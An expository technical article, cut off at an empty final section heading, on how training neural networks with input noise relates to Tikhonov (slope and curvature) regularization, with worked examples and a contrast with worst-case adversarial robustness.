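# Training neural networks with input noise: its equivalence to Tikhonov regularization and its limits against adversarial perturbations

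## What are noise training, Tikhonov regularization and worst-case robustness?

Noise training adds fresh random noise to each input every time a neural network processes it during training, while the correct answer stays the same. Engineers use it to keep networks from memorizing their training data. Averaged over the noise, it acts like a penalty on how fast the network's output changes as its input changes. This kind of penalty is called Tikhonov regularization. For a linear model with squared error, the two methods are exactly equivalent, whatever the size of the noise. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived an approximate equivalence for neural networks when the noise is small. Worst-case robustness instead concerns disturbances that someone deliberately chooses to make the model fail.

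### Training loss and overfitting

A network computes an output $f(x)$ from an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The output also depends on the network's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Each training example pairs an input $x$ with a target $t$, the answer the network should give (for a classifier, the label of the right class). A loss function measures how poorly the output matches the target. For numerical targets, a common choice is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f(x)-t)^2$, where the one half only simplifies the derivatives. The training loss is the average loss over all the examples, and training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it.

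A low training loss can mislead, because the training examples contain chance variation as well as real patterns. *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (Bishop, 1995) illustrates this by fitting polynomials to data from a smooth curve with random errors added to the measured values. A polynomial with too few coefficients cannot follow the curve. If it has too many, it also fits the errors and then predicts badly on new data, which is called overfitting.

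Regularization keeps the flexible model and changes the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{training loss} + \lambda\,\Omega(f).$$

Here $\Omega$ is a penalty that is larger for less plausible functions, usually rougher ones, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the penalty counts. A very small $\lambda$ leaves the overfitting in place, and a very large one makes the model too constrained to fit the data. The simplest penalty is half the sum of the squared weights. Neural network researchers call it weight decay, and for linear models statisticians call the resulting method ridge regression.

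### Slope and curvature

A penalty can also act on the function itself, through its derivatives with respect to the input. (Training uses different derivatives, those of the loss with respect to the weights.) For a network with a single output, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of $d$ first derivatives, one per input coordinate. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only that coordinate changes. The gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, and its length $\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert$ is the slope in that direction. If the gradient at some input is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, so a step of 0.01 along it raises the output by about 0.05. A step of the same size at right angles to it barely changes the output.

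A classifier usually outputs one score for each class, and each score has its own gradient. These gradients are the rows of the Jacobian, a matrix with one column per input coordinate.

Second derivatives describe how the slope changes from place to place, which is the function's curvature. They are zero for a straight line or a tilted plane. Along a given direction, the second derivative is positive where the function bends upward, like the inside of a bowl, and negative where it bends downward. In the example above, the step of 0.01 raises the output by about 0.05, rather than exactly 0.05, because the slope can change along the way.

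### The two procedures

In noise training, the training program replaces each input $x$ by $x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a vector of $d$ independent random numbers, usually Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The target $t$ does not change. The program draws a new $\varepsilon$ each time it uses an example, because a flexible network could fit the shifted inputs as closely as the originals if each example kept the same $\varepsilon$. Fresh draws instead train the network on many slightly different inputs with the same target. Bishop's intuition is that the noise "smears out" each data point and so makes it hard to fit precisely.

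Tikhonov regularization adds to the training loss a penalty on the squared size of a function's derivatives or, for a linear model, of its weights. The Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov developed the method in the early 1960s for ill-posed problems. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Ill-posed problems* defines these as problems that may have no solution, more than one solution, or a solution that changes abruptly when the data change by an arbitrarily small amount. Its article *Tikhonov-Phillips regularization* records that his original penalty was a Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a function's derivatives along with its values. For a linear function, penalizing the squared derivatives is the same as penalizing the squared weights, because the gradient of $w\cdot x = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$ is the weight vector $w$ at every input.

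### The linear case

Take a linear model that predicts $w\cdot x$, with loss $\tfrac12(w\cdot x-t)^2$. Write $e = w\cdot x - t$ for its error on the clean input. Noise changes the prediction to $w\cdot x + w\cdot\varepsilon$, so the noisy loss is

$$\tfrac12(e + w\cdot\varepsilon)^2 = \tfrac12 e^2 + e\,(w\cdot\varepsilon) + \tfrac12 (w\cdot\varepsilon)^2 .$$

Now average over the noise, an operation written $\mathbb{E}$. The middle term vanishes, because each coordinate of $\varepsilon$ has mean zero. In the last term the products $\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j$ of two different coordinates also average to zero, and each square $\varepsilon_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. What remains is

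$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\big(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-t\big)^2 = \tfrac12(w\cdot x-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The right-hand side is the clean loss plus a ridge penalty. No step involved an approximation, so the identity holds for noise of any size. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, reach the same formula from a more general theory of noisy inputs and likewise note that for linear regression it is exact.

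For example, let $w=(2,-1)$, $x=(3,1)$ and $t=4$. The prediction is $6-1=5$, so the error is 1 and the clean loss is 0.5. With $\sigma=0.5$ the penalty is $\tfrac12\times0.25\times(4+1)=0.625$, so the expected noisy loss should be 1.125. The derivation used only the mean and variance of the noise and the lack of correlation between coordinates, so the result can be checked by hand with non-Gaussian noise that moves each coordinate of the input by $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ with equal chance. The four equally likely errors are then 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and $-0.5$. Their squares add up to 9, so the expected loss is $\tfrac12\times\tfrac94=1.125$, as predicted.

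The weights $(1.5, 0.5)$ also predict 5 for this input, so the two models have the same clean loss. But the squares of these weights sum to 2.5 instead of 5, and their expected noisy loss is 0.8125. Noise training favors them because smaller weights pass less of the noise through to the output.

Across a whole dataset the penalty falls unevenly. Suppose for simplicity that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have mean zero, and let $s^2$ be the variance of one of them. By Bishop's analysis of weight decay, the penalty then multiplies the weight that plain least squares would have chosen for that coordinate by

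$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, a coordinate of variance 1 keeps 80% of its weight, and a coordinate of variance 0.05 keeps about 17%. The model learns to rely less on inputs that vary little compared with the noise. In the analysis in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025), input noise adds its variance to every direction of the input distribution, which gives the denominator $s^2+\sigma^2$.

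If the model has a constant term, predicting $w\cdot x+b$, the penalty does not include $b$ because the noise does not affect it. The equivalence holds for the average over infinitely many noise draws, but a real training run uses finitely many. *How Data Augmentation affects Optimization for Linear Regression* (2020) studies this case, with new Gaussian noise at each step of gradient descent. A ridge solution minimizes the averaged loss, but individual steps still vary around the average.

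### Chosen perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered inputs "adversarial examples". They used optimization to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it a particular wrong label. In one experiment, they compared such changes with random noise on two small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ on every pixel caused no errors on the training images in either network. Adversarial perturbations with an average size per pixel of only 0.058 for one network and 0.065 for the other reduced accuracy on those images to zero. Both networks were regularized with weight decay, so the experiment does not show how a noise-trained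 network would have fared. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describe state-of-the-art classifiers in general as fairly robust to random noise but vulnerable to worst-case changes.

Resistance to noise and resistance to chosen perturbations correspond to two training objectives, which Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set out in a common notation. Write $L$ for the loss on one example and $r$ for the largest perturbation allowed. For a training set of $n$ examples the objectives are

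$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average case:}\quad & \min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\, L\big(f(x_i+\varepsilon),\,t_i\big),\\[4pt]
\text{worst case:}\quad & \min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\, L\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,t_i\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Noise training averages the loss over random vectors $\varepsilon$, so a rare direction that greatly increases the loss counts only in proportion to its probability. Worst-case robustness considers every perturbation $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most $r$ and counts only the most damaging one. Much of the literature instead limits the change to each pixel separately.

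Training on the second objective is called adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that it is appealing because a small worst-case loss on an example means no allowed perturbation of that example can fool the network. Nobody can compute the worst-case loss exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so their method approximates it. The method repeatedly changes the input in small steps that increase the loss, moving the input back into the allowed region whenever it leaves. It then updates the weights on the altered input.

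For the linear model the maximum has a formula. A perturbation changes the error from $e$ to $e+w\cdot\delta$, and among all $\delta$ of length at most $r$ the largest possible change is $r\lVert w\rVert$, which occurs when $\delta$ lies along $w$. So

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\tfrac12\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)-t\big)^2=\tfrac12\big(|e|+r\lVert w\rVert\big)^2 .$$

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version that covers other ways of measuring the perturbation. For example, if the limit applies to each coordinate separately, the sum of the absolute values of the weights replaces $\lVert w\rVert$. In the example with weights $(2,-1)$ and $r=0.5$, the worst-case loss is about 2.24, compared with an average loss of 1.125 under noise with $\sigma=0.5$. The smaller weights $(1.5,0.5)$ reduce the worst-case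 loss to about 1.60 and also give a lower average loss under noise.

This agreement arises because both formulas depend on the model only through its clean error and the length of its weight vector. Since $(a+b)^2$ never exceeds $2a^2+2b^2$, the worst-case loss of a linear model is at most twice its expected noisy loss as long as $r\le\sigma$. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ridge regression and adversarial training produced very similar weights over a range of settings, although a large enough $r$ makes the adversarially trained weights exactly zero. In high dimensions the bound is weaker than it looks, because it covers only perturbations of length up to $\sigma$, while a typical noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt d$.

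A neural network's gradient varies with the input, so no single vector $w$ describes it. Its curvature is also generally nonzero, so noise can shift its average output as well as add variance. This raises the questions of what penalty replaces $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ when the model is nonlinear, and whether a low average loss under noise still limits the largest loss in a ball around the input.

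## How does small input noise become a penalty on slope and curvature?

When the noise is small, the loss near a training input is approximately quadratic, so its average over the noise has a simple formula. For a network with squared error, this formula contains the slope penalty from the linear case, evaluated separately at each training input. It also contains a term that multiplies the network's curvature by its prediction error.

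### Averaging the loss over the noise

Hold the weights and the target fixed, and treat the loss on one example as a function $L(x)$ of the input alone. Its second derivatives form a $d\times d$ matrix, the Hessian $\nabla^2 L$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial x_i\partial x_j$. The second-order Taylor expansion around the clean input is

$$L(x+\varepsilon)\approx L(x)+\nabla L(x)\cdot\varepsilon+\frac12\sum_{i,j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}.$$

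As in the linear case, the middle term averages to zero. The last term depends on the averages $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j]$, which form the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the noise. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise on each coordinate, and its other entries measure how far two coordinates of the noise move together. So

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\varepsilon)\approx L(x)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma\,\nabla^2L(x)\big),$$

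where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the coordinates of the noise are independent and all have variance $\sigma^2$, only the diagonal of the Hessian matters, and the penalty becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\Delta L(x),\qquad \Delta L=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The sum $\Delta L$ is the Laplacian of the loss. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) states the result in this form. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues also derive it in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* and note that it holds for any loss function. The penalty is easiest to understand in one dimension. Where the loss curves upward, a step in one direction raises it by more than an equal step in the other direction lowers it, so the average over both steps is higher than the loss at the starting point. For Gaussian noise, the third-order terms of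 the expansion also average to zero by symmetry, and the first neglected term is proportional to $\sigma^4$. Halving $\sigma$ therefore divides the penalty by 4 and its leading error by 16.

The first-order term disappears only if the noise has mean zero. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) analyses a method that corrupts randomly chosen pixels, where the average change depends on the pixel's original value. A first-order term therefore remains, and its maximum size is greatest for pure black or white pixels and zero for mid-gray ones. Even zero-mean noise removes the term only on average. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024), which applies the same expansion to noise on the weights, points out that the first-order term can still have large effects on the course of training.

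The general formula with $\Sigma$ matters when noise coordinates are correlated. For the linear model with weights $(2,-1)$ from the earlier example, the penalty is $\tfrac12 w^\top\Sigma w$, which is half the variance of the noise in its prediction. Suppose the noise on each coordinate has standard deviation 0.5. If the coordinates are independent, the penalty is 0.625, as before. If the noise adds the same random number to both coordinates, the two effects on the prediction partly cancel and the penalty falls to 0.125. If it adds opposite numbers, the effects reinforce each other and the penalty rises to 1.125.

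*Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to recognize which digit a person is imagining from magnetic recordings of brain activity. Eye movements and heartbeats contaminate these recordings in patterns that spread across many sensors. The researchers extract these patterns and add them back in random amounts, instead of adding independent noise to every sensor. This penalizes the network's sensitivity mainly along the directions in which eye and heart signals vary.

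### The penalty for squared error

The Laplacian of the loss mixes properties of the network with properties of the loss function. The chain rule separates them. For $L=\tfrac12(f-t)^2$, the first derivative with respect to $x_i$ is $(f-t)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Differentiating this product once more gives

$$\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial x_i^2}=\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2+(f-t)\,\frac{\partial^2f}{\partial x_i^2},$$

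and summing over the coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\varepsilon)\approx\tfrac12(f-t)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[\underbrace{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}_{\text{slope}}+\underbrace{(f-t)\,\Delta f}_{\text{curvature}}\Big].$$

Bishop's printed version of this formula mistakenly includes an extra factor of ½ in the curvature term. The correct factor is 1, as above and in the formula of Rifai and colleagues. For a linear model, $\Delta f=0$ and $\nabla f=w$, so the bracket reduces to $\lVert w\rVert^2$ and the formula is the ridge penalty again. A network with several outputs has one such bracket for each output, and the slope terms add up to the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian.

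The two terms correspond to two different effects of the noise on the output. The average of a squared error is always the squared error of the average output plus the variance of the output:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12\big(f(x+\varepsilon)-t\big)^2=\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}f(x+\varepsilon)-t\big)^2+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}f(x+\varepsilon).$$

For small noise, the output's variance is about $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, and half of it is the slope term. The average output is about $f+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\Delta f$, so curvature shifts it from the clean output. This shift raises the loss if it moves the output away from the target and lowers the loss if it moves the output closer, which is why the prediction error multiplies the curvature. In contrast, An shows in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* that weak noise on the network's output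 changes the training objective only by a constant and so cannot improve generalization.

A single tanh unit is enough to see both terms at work. Let $f(x)=\tanh(2x)$, with input $x=0.5$, target $t=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$.

- The output is $\tanh(1)\approx0.762$, so the error is about $-0.238$ and the clean loss is about 0.0284.
- The first derivative is $2(1-f^2)\approx0.840$, and its square, the slope part of the bracket, is about 0.706.
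- The second derivative is $-8f(1-f^2)\approx-2.559$. Multiplied by the error, it gives a curvature part of about 0.610.
- The bracket is about 1.316. Multiplied by $\sigma^2/2=0.005$, it gives a penalty of about 0.0066, which is 23% of the clean loss.

Numerically integrating the noisy loss over the Gaussian gives a true increase of about 0.0070, so the second-order formula accounts for most of it. The slope term alone would give 0.0035, and the version with the extra ½ would give 0.0051.

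Here the curvature term is positive because the unit's output lies below the target and the function bends downward. Noise lowers the average output from 0.762 to about 0.749, further from the target of 1. If only the target changes, to $t=0.5$, the output is too high and noise moves its average closer to the target. The curvature term becomes about $-0.669$, which nearly cancels the slope term. With $t=0$, the curvature term is about $-1.949$. The whole penalty is then negative, about $-0.0062$, so the expected noisy loss is lower than the clean loss.

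### The penalty for cross-entropy

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes, the network outputs a score $z(x)$, called a logit, and converts it to a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ for class 1. The target $t$ is 1 or 0. The first derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is $p-t$, and the second derivative is $p(1-p)$. The same chain rule then gives

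$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\varepsilon)\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Big[p(1-p)\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2+(p-t)\,\Delta z\Big].$$

Unlike with squared error, the slope term here is weighted by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. A confident classifier can therefore have steep logits with little penalty, because a small change in a large logit hardly changes the loss.

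Noise training with cross-entropy therefore does not always favor smaller weights. Suppose an example of class 1 has a logit of 2 and the logit's gradient has length 3. Then $p\approx0.88$, and the slope part of the bracket is $p(1-p)\times3^2\approx0.105\times9\approx0.94$. Multiplying all the logits by 3 triples the gradient's length, but it also raises $p$ to about 0.998, and the slope part falls to about 0.20. The factor $p(1-p)$ is also small when the network is confidently wrong. At $p=0.01$ with $t=1$, the slope term nearly disappears, while the curvature term is multiplied by $-0.99$.

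Bishop writes the cross-entropy penalty in terms of the probability rather than the logit. After dropping every term that contains the prediction error, he obtains a slope term proportional to

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

This equals $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla z\rVert^2$, because $\nabla p=p(1-p)\nabla z$. The weight on the squared derivative depends on the network's prediction. Bishop notes that this quantity does not have the standard Tikhonov form, in which the weight may depend on the input but not on the function itself.

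With more than two classes there is one logit $z_k$ and one probability $p_k$ per class. The number $p(1-p)$ becomes the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, which has $p_k(1-p_k)$ on the diagonal and $-p_kp_l$ elsewhere. Ballyk and colleagues give the slope term for general noise covariance as

$$\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big[(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\,J\Sigma J^\top\big],$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits. For independent noise of equal variance this equals

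$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\lVert\nabla z_k-\bar g\rVert^2,\qquad \bar g=\sum_k p_k\nabla z_k .$$

The penalty thus measures how far the gradients of the different logits spread around their average. If noise raises or lowers all the logits by the same amount, the probabilities do not change and the spread is zero. The sum also shows that the slope term is never negative, which *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) cites as the condition for a valid regularizer. As one probability approaches 1, the average $\bar g$ approaches that class's gradient and the other classes receive almost no weight, so the term approaches zero, as it does with two classes.

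### How researchers arrived at the result

By the early 1990s, several experiments had shown that noisy inputs could improve a network's performance on new data. Matsuoka (1992), in *Noise injection into inputs in back-propagation learning*, analyzed the effect mathematically and concluded that training with noise amounts to reducing the network's sensitivity to its inputs, but the derivation contained mistakes. In *A comment on noise injection into inputs in backpropagation* (Chandran and Matsuoka, 1994), Chandran objected to an assumption behind the equation for sensitivity, and Matsuoka accepted the objection. Grandvalet and Canu (1995), in *Comments on "Noise injection into inputs in back propagation learning"*, argued that a calculation error had also led to inadequate conclusions, and they corrected both. Bishop describes the problem as an inconsistent Taylor expansion that mishandled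 the second-order terms.

A textbook chapter by Reed and Marks (1999), *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs*, starts from the linear approximation $f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\varepsilon$, squares the resulting error and averages. This gives the clean loss plus a slope penalty of order $\sigma^2$. The linear approximation drops the curvature term, which is the product of the prediction error and the second-order part of $f$, even though it is also of order $\sigma^2$. The second-order version is in an appendix to the book. The chapter also distinguishes noise training, which reduces the gradient at the training points, from regularization theory, which usually penalizes it over the whole input space. In the book's example, a network with 671 weights and only 31 training points learns a needlessly complicated boundary between two classes, but learns a much smoother one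 when Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.1$ is added to the inputs.

Webb (1994), in *Functional approximation by feed-forward networks*, derived the penalty from a different problem. Webb assumed that the training data were clean but the inputs would be noisy in use, and asked which function would then have the smallest expected squared error. For small noise, it is the function that minimizes the training loss plus a specific regularization term. Webb tested the approach on locating a point source from the signals of receivers behind a lens. Training with noise minimizes the same expected error, so the two problems share a formula, and Bishop credits Webb with deriving the slope-and-curvature penalty first. Bishop's main contribution was the argument that training can omit the curvature term.

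At the University of Washington, Russell Reed, Robert Marks and Seho Oh studied the same procedure under the name "jitter". Reed, Oh and Marks (1992), in *Regularization using jittered training data*, showed that for small variance it is equivalent to regularization with a derivative penalty. Later that year they found a case in which the effect of noise on the output has an exact formula, for noise of any size. Reed, Marks and Oh, in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input Data*, considered a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. Its hidden units apply the Gaussian cumulative distribution function $G$, an S-shaped curve much like the usual sigmoid. For a hidden unit with weights $w$ and threshold $\theta$,

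$$\mathbb{E}\,G\big(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-\theta\big)=G\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x-\theta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2}}\right).$$

Averaging over the noise therefore lowers the gain of each S-curve, making it less steep. The change resembles weight decay but acts mostly on large weights. With $\sigma=0.1$, the effective length of a weight vector shrinks from 2 to about 1.96, or from 50 to about 9.8, and it cannot exceed $1/\sigma = 10$.

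The researchers checked the formula on a network with two inputs and three hidden units. Averaging 2,000 noisy samples at each point of a grid took about 20 hours on a personal computer of the time, while rescaling the units took a few seconds, and the two results agreed closely. The exact formula does not extend to networks with more layers or a nonlinear output. It also gives the average output rather than the average loss, so it includes the shift in output caused by curvature but not the variance that produces the slope term. In *Similarities of error regularization, sigmoid gain scaling, target smoothing, and training with jitter*, Reed, Marks and Oh (1995) later concluded that the four methods give very similar results in certain important cases, though jitter needs much more computation than gain scaling.

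Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, extended the analysis from noise to any distortion that should leave the answer unchanged, such as a slight rotation of a handwritten digit. If $x'$ is the distorted input, then

$$\tfrac12\big(f(x')-t\big)^2=\tfrac12\big(f(x)-t\big)^2+\tfrac12\big(f(x')-f(x)\big)^2+\big(f(x)-t\big)\big(f(x')-f(x)\big).$$

This identity is exact. The second term on the right penalizes any change in the output, and the third depends on whether the change increases or reduces the existing error. When the distortion is small Gaussian noise, their averages are the slope term and the curvature term. Leen therefore treats Bishop's result as a special case, but acknowledges that Bishop found it first.

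### Why minimizing the full penalty is unsafe

With a formula for the penalty, a training program could in principle minimize the clean loss plus the penalty directly, instead of adding noise and averaging over many random draws. The slope term is never negative because it is built from squares. The curvature term is a product of two quantities that can each be positive or negative, and it has no lower bound. Bishop rejected the full formula as the basis of a training algorithm for this reason, and also because it would be computationally demanding, since adjusting the weights would require derivatives of the network's second derivatives.

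A model with one weight shows how the minimization fails. Let $f(x)=ax^2$, and train it on the single example $x=0$, $t=1$. The output at $x=0$ is zero for every $a$, so the error is always $-1$ and the clean loss is always 0.5. The slope at that point is zero and the second derivative is $2a$, so the clean loss plus the penalty is

$$0.5-a\sigma^2 .$$

A program that minimizes this expression will increase $a$ forever. The true expected loss under Gaussian noise contains one more term, because $\mathbb{E}\,\varepsilon^4=3\sigma^4$:

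$$\mathbb{E}\,\tfrac12(a\varepsilon^2-1)^2=0.5-a\sigma^2+\tfrac32a^2\sigma^4 .$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $a=100$, the approximate objective is $-0.5$, although a squared error cannot be negative. The true value is 1, twice the clean loss, so training with actual noise would stop well before this point. The small-noise approximation fails here because the curvature is so large that the neglected terms dominate.

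However, noise training does not always produce a flatter function. In this example, the true noisy loss is smallest at $a=1/(3\sigma^2)$, or about 33 for $\sigma=0.1$, even though the clean loss is the same for every curvature. Since the model cannot fit the target at $x=0$, it lowers its expected error by bending sharply upward on both sides. Rifai and colleagues warn that when a network's predictions are too high or too low on average, the penalty may encourage very large second derivatives. They instead keep the inputs of the main loss clean and add an explicit slope penalty evaluated at noisy inputs. To second order, this adds a nonnegative penalty on the squared second derivatives and a term in third derivatives, which they leave in the remainder. Bishop instead argued that for small noise the curvature term vanishes at the minimum of the total loss, so training can use the slope term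 alone.

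## When can the curvature term be dropped?

The curvature term's value is negligible at the minimum of the training objective, which is why Bishop dropped it, but the term still affects where the minimum lies. When the target is a curved function of the input, training with noise and training with only the slope penalty therefore produce different functions, and the difference is of the same order in $\sigma$ as the effect of the noise itself. For linear targets, the two functions agree to that order. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, both approach the unregularized solution as $\sigma$ goes to zero.

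### Bishop's argument

Training data can contain different targets for the same input. Under squared error, the best prediction at input $x$ is the average target there, $m(x)$. If 70% of the examples at some input have target 1 and the rest have target 0, the best output is 0.7. The error is then $-0.3$ on 70% of the examples and $+0.7$ on the other 30%, which averages to zero. The curvature term multiplies all these errors by the same number, $\Delta f(x)$, so it also averages to zero at that input. Bishop emphasizes that this does not require the individual errors to be small.

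Noise moves the best function away from $m$. The penalty is proportional to $\sigma^2$, so the shift is too, and the average error at each input is of order $\sigma^2$. The curvature term multiplies that error by a further $\sigma^2$, which makes its contribution at the minimum of order $\sigma^4$. Bishop concludes that training can use the simpler objective

$$\tfrac12(f-t)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2,$$

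and that the same function, and hence the same set of weights, minimizes this objective and the full one.

The argument assumes unlimited data, because without it there is no meaningful average target at each input. It also assumes a network flexible enough to represent $m$. The model $ax^2$ from the previous section fails this condition, because its error at $x=0$ is $-1$ for every $a$. Finally, $\sigma$ must be small enough for the second-order expansion to hold. Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron (1997), in *Noise Injection*, relate Gaussian noise to heat diffusion and show that the expansion's accuracy depends on how smooth the network is overall.

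Large networks can often fit every training label exactly, which allows a shorter argument. If $f(x_i)=t_i$ at every training point, each error is zero, so the curvature term vanishes without averaging over targets. *Staying on the Manifold* uses this argument to derive the slope penalty and infers that training will lead to a function that is flat near the data.

### A test on a sine wave

We can check whether the two objectives share a minimizer by using a case where both minimizers have exact formulas. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line, the average target is $m(x)=\sin(\omega x)$, and $f$ can be any smooth function.

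Under noise training, a noisy input $x$ may have come from any clean input $x-\varepsilon$, and the best output is the average of the targets at those clean inputs. As Reed and colleagues showed, for evenly spread inputs this average is the convolution of the target with the noise density, which for Gaussian noise means Gaussian smoothing of the target. For the sine wave,

$$\mathbb{E}\sin\big(\omega(x-\varepsilon)\big)=\sin(\omega x)\,\mathbb{E}\cos(\omega\varepsilon)-\cos(\omega x)\,\mathbb{E}\sin(\omega\varepsilon)=e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}\sin(\omega x).$$

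The average of $\sin(\omega\varepsilon)$ is zero by symmetry, and the average of $\cos(\omega\varepsilon)$ for Gaussian $\varepsilon$ is $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. Training with noise therefore keeps the shape of the wave but reduces its height.

With the slope penalty alone, the calculus of variations gives an equation that the best function must satisfy everywhere:

$$f(x)-\sigma^2f''(x)=\sin(\omega x).$$

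Substituting $f=A\sin(\omega x)$ gives $A(1+\sigma^2\omega^2)=1$, so this solution is also a sine wave, with height $1/(1+\sigma^2\omega^2)$.

At $\sigma\omega=0.5$, noise training reduces the height from 1 to 0.88 and the slope penalty reduces it to 0.80. For small noise the two heights are approximately

$$1-\tfrac12\sigma^2\omega^2\quad\text{(noise training)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\sigma^2\omega^2\quad\text{(slope penalty)}.$$

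The unregularized solution has height 1, and the slope penalty shrinks the wave twice as much as training with noise does. The slope-penalized solution is therefore about as far from the noise-trained solution as the unregularized one is.

Keeping the curvature term gives a height of exactly $1-\tfrac12\sigma^2\omega^2$, which has the correct first-order behavior:

| $\sigma\omega$ | Noise training | Slope and curvature terms | Slope term alone |
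|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.875 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.135 | −1.000 | 0.200 |

The noise in the last row is far too large for the small-noise expansion. At that level, the two-term penalty turns the wave upside down, while the slope term alone happens to give a reasonable answer. The slope penalty can therefore be a safer objective, even though it is less accurate as an approximation for small noise.

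### Why a negligible term moves the minimum

The sine wave also shows where the argument goes wrong. Consider only functions of the form $A\sin(\omega x)$ and write $k=\sigma^2\omega^2$. Averaged over a full period and multiplied by 4 to remove fractions, the objective is

$$\underbrace{(A-1)^2}_{\text{clean loss}}+\underbrace{kA^2}_{\text{slope}}+\underbrace{kA(1-A)}_{\text{curvature}},$$

apart from a constant for any random variation in the targets.

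At $A=1-k/2$, the curvature part is about $k^2/2$ and the slope part about $k$, so for small noise the curvature part is negligible in size, as Bishop calculated. But the position of the minimum depends on how the terms change with $A$, not on their size. Near $A=1$, the derivative of the slope part is about $2k$ and that of the curvature part is about $-k$. Both are of order $\sigma^2$, so both affect how far the minimum moves. The curvature part offsets half of the slope part's pull toward a flatter wave, and dropping it removes that offset.

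The same thing happens for any curved target. The curvature term contains the product $(f-m)\,\Delta f$, whose first factor is close to zero at the minimum. If $f$ changes by a small amount $\delta$ at some input, the product still changes by about $\delta\,\Delta f$, which need not be small compared with $\delta$.

Reed and Marks (1999), in *Jitter Calculations*, explain that training with input noise pushes the function's average around each training point toward the target. At the crest of the sine wave, noise already brings this average below the target, and flattening the wave lowers it further. The curvature term, unlike the slope term, accounts for the resulting increase in error.

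Bishop also proposed training on clean data and then correcting the weights with a formula based on the slope term. For the sine wave, this correction changes the height by $-k$, twice the correct first-order change. Leen takes the same step as Bishop for general distortions of the input, and the same objection applies. Leen adds that the claimed equivalence concerns only the final weights, since the two objectives could behave differently during training.

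An exact fit to the labels makes the curvature term zero but does not remove the problem, because a small change in the output at a training point still changes the term in proportion to $\Delta f$. If two networks both fit every label exactly, the slope term alone is enough to compare their expected noisy losses to order $\sigma^2$. This does not show that the network that minimizes the noisy loss fits every label.

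In 1996, An concluded from a derivation of the training objective that the penalty terms from input noise are "related to, but distinct from" those used in regularization methods. The sine wave is a simple example of this distinction.

### When the two methods agree

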